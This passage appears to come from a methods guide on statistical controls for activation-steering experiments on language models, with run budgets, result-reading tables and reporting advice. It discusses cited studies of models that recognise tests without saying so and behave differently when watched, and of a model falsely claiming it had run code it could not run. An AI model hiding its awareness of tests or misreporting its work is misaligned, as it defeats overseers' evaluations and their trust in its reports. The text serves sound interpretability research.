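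A control should get the same choices as the target, because otherwise the comparison can exaggerate the effect. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested whether an activation oracle could tell when a model had recognised a test. The best of 18 ways to question the oracle scored 0.632, where 0.5 is chance. With the oracle's special training switched off, the same question scored 0.362, but the best of the 18 for that version scored 0.580. The training therefore appeared to help much less when each version was scored on its own best question.

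In the invented study, the researcher can partly fill the gap by running 19 control vectors at all 32 layers on 20 of the first 100 pairs. Suppose the control vectors' average effect peaks at layer 20, and subtracting it leaves the target's peak at layer 14. The counts in the table include everything except the sampled answers.

| Stage | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 200 + 100 + 100 prompts | 400 |
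| Zero vector | 100 prompts × 2 | 200 |
| Layer choice | 100 pairs × 32 layers | 3,200 |
| Held-out test | 100 pairs × 100 vectors | 10,000 |
| Opposite sign | 100 pairs | 100 |
| Control prompts | 100 prompts | 100 |
| Control vectors at every layer | 20 pairs × 32 layers × 19 vectors | 12,160 |
| **Total for one model** | | **26,160** |
| **Total for five training runs** | 5 × 26,160 | **130,800** |

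Repeating the whole study on five separately trained models takes about a fifth as many runs as the full grid on one model. Sampling 3,000 answers per model may take longer than everything else, because the model has to generate them token by token. The table also leaves out pretraining the four extra models, which takes by far the most compute.

### Reading the results together

A control is most informative in combination with the others. The table lists common patterns and what to try next.

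| Result | Likely reading | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The zero vector changes the output about as much as the target vector | The difference comes from the code or the batch shape | Give both runs the same arithmetic |
| Target and control vectors have similar effects | Any push of this size at this layer works | Try a smaller push, and plot the controls by layer |
| The target beats random vectors but not vectors for other behaviours | The effect doesn't depend on the vector's intended meaning | Test a further consequence of the proposed change |
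| Target and control prompts both move | The vector pushes towards an answer or a style | Compare the changes in logits, and reverse the question |
| Adding and subtracting the vector have the same effect | The push probably damages the computation | Read the outputs, and lower the strength |
| The effect is large on the first half of the pairs and small on the second | The layer won partly by luck | Report the second figure |
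| The logits move but the sampled behaviour doesn't | The push is too weak to change the choice, or the logits measure something else | Sample at several strengths |
| The effect holds across prompts but not training runs | It is a property of this model | Limit the claim to this model |
| The effect appears in every run, but at different layers | The recipe works, but the claim about position fails | Test a claim about function on new runs |

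Real studies often have some of these controls but not others. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer when it recognised a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. They then steered it with a vector for "this is an evaluation". They chose the layers and strength on separate prompts, checked that performance did not suffer, and applied the same settings to 14 sets of prompts. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers without steering, 40.8% with steering towards "evaluation", and 0.2% with steering towards "deployment".

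This is good evidence that the vector's effect carries over to new prompts and depends on its direction. The main results compare steering with no steering and with changes to the system prompt, so they don't show how often a random vector of the same length would produce the symbol. On the MMLU exam questions, the rate was already 99.7%, so steering towards "evaluation" could barely raise it.

### What to report

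A reader needs the following to judge a steering result:

- the claim and the result that would count against it, as written before the final test
- the number of prompt pairs and templates, and which of them the researcher used to choose the layer
- every layer, strength and vector tried, including those dropped
- the length of the added vector relative to typical activations
- how the researcher made the control vectors, and the effect of each one
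- the change on each group of control prompts, with its interval and starting point
- the noise floor, number format and batch size
- what each seed changed, the result for each seed, and how well the seeds agree

For the last item, Barez and colleagues suggest averaging the similarity between all pairs of results. If *K* seeds give the results *F*₁ to *F*ₖ, then

agreement = Σ Align(*F*ᵢ, *F*ⱼ) / (*K*(*K* − 1)), summed over all *i* ≠ *j*

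Align is any measure of similarity, such as the Jaccard index for circuits or the cosine for steering vectors. If three vectors built from different prompts have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the agreement is 0.8. The cosine only makes sense within one model or between versions that share their pretraining. Models with different starting weights have unrelated axes, so for them Align has to compare the vectors' effects instead.

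Runs with different seeds can also produce different vectors but support the same conclusion. When *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) repeated its method with a second seed, the number of vectors and how finely they divided up the concepts both changed. But the vectors still scored higher than a standard difference of averages in every combination of model and layer. Reporting only one of these results would make the method look either more or less stable than it is. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) plots standard deviations across seeds for its overall score and for each of its three parts (concept, instruction-following and fluency), so readers can see how stable each one is.

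Barez and colleagues also propose a specificity score, which divides the size of the target effect by the total size of the effects on the target and all control behaviours. This score is hard to compare between studies because it falls as the number of controls rises. For example, a target effect of 2.2 logits scores 0.96 with one control behaviour that moves by 0.1 logits, but 0.69 with ten such behaviours. Reporting the effect on each behaviour separately avoids this problem.

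### How much is enough?

Researchers disagree about how many of these controls a study needs. Barez and colleagues want every method assessed on five dimensions: whether its scores match real causal effects, how much of the behaviour it explains, stability, causal validity, and usefulness to people. They concede that this may take too many resources for large studies, and that thresholds for success, such as the suggested Jaccard index of 0.8, may lack a theoretical basis.

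*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies to the objection about compute that many null models require no retraining, that researchers can resample saved activations, and that 20 null draws can be enough. In the invented study, using 20 control vectors instead of 99 would cut the held-out test from 10,000 runs to 2,100. The reply is convincing for controls like these, but it doesn't address the compute needed for a second pretraining run.

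The same paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses. This seems right, since someone trying out 50 vectors in an afternoon would gain little from running 99 controls for each. But a claim that comes out of exploratory work is not exempt.

*Dead Salmons* argues that many of the improvements in methods so far, such as random baselines and limits on a probe's flexibility, are themselves statistical controls that researchers introduced one method at a time. This is its response to the view that better methods will make these checks unnecessary.

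Some researchers instead judge an explanation by its usefulness. If a vector reliably reduces harmful answers, they may not need to know why it works, though they still need a comparison. *Dead Salmons* largely shares this practical outlook, but argues that a test of usefulness can also produce false discoveries if it has no null model or measure of uncertainty. Hsu and colleagues, for example, compare the concept direction with random directions whose strength is learned. Without that comparison, someone who only wants high scores would credit the concept direction with gains that came from tuning.

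The lack of released training runs is harder to answer. Trott accepts that most models have no public seeds or training snapshots and that the available models are not a representative sample of possible ones. But Trott argues that a general claim is no less important because it is hard to test. Researchers can use Pythia and OLMo 2, and a study doesn't have to cover all five of Trott's axes. For example, comparing where a mechanism sits in different models doesn't require training snapshots.

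Trott also accepts that a study of one model does not need to generalise. This settles much of the disagreement, because the required controls then depend on how the researcher words the claim. Donnelly and colleagues trained only one model, because each model takes several training stages, each followed by checks. They say using other base models and training methods would make the results more robust. Their results can still show what happens in the model they trained.

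### Working with one closed model

Outside researchers usually can't change a closed model's activations, so they can't use the control vectors and patches in this reference. They can still sample many answers, use control prompts and change the system prompt. Donnelly and colleagues' prompt experiment could be run this way. Telling their model that it was in an evaluation raised the rate of § on HarmBench from 5.0% to 94.3%, and telling it that it was not lowered the rate to zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had little effect (3.3%). An experimenter who tried only the last wording could have concluded that such statements don't affect the model.

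Two measures of a closed model's behaviour can also give conflicting results. Donnelly and colleagues cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Without access to the activations, it is hard to tell what the model recognised during the task.

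A model's developer can run every control except those that need another pretraining run, and may also have snapshots and fine-tuned variants. Anthropic has reported steering experiments in several system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects of suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated, in honeypot scenarios, which tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer audits. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the researchers steered along sparse autoencoder features related to evaluations, which had become active more often late in training. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that steering against awareness of graders affected how the model communicated in coding tasks.

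The experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 shows why such results need control prompts as well as control vectors. The system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful system prompts. The model may therefore behave worse in real use than in tests. But the card also suggests that reasoning about whether a prompt is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same reasoning would occur in real use. According to thezvi, this should not be very difficult to test.

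One control would be to apply the same steering to realistic harmful requests that the model shows no sign of treating as tests. If the model cooperates more with these requests too, the steering probably impairs the model's recognition of misuse, or its behaviour in general. Steering with vectors of the same length for unrelated concepts would help distinguish these possibilities.

In its section on model internals, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 instead uses a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. A Claude-based investigator searched these descriptions for thoughts missing from the model's text. In one conversation, the model claimed that its new game strategy had won in test runs, although it had no way to run code. The tool's description indicated that the model "never actually ran it in the session".

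This section describes no steering or control interventions, so it gives evidence about what the tool can read from the activations, but not about what caused the behaviour. All the activations came from an early snapshot, and most came from conversations that monitoring had flagged as concerning. Running the tool on a random sample of ordinary conversations would show how often it produces similar descriptions when nothing is wrong, and running it on the final snapshot would show whether the findings apply to the released model.

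The card's behavioural audit is much larger, with about 4,100 investigations per model and 95% intervals. The investigations come from about 2,100 starting instructions, with two investigator models each exploring the same conversation scenarios. The starting instruction is therefore the right unit to resample, just as the template is for prompt pairs that share one.
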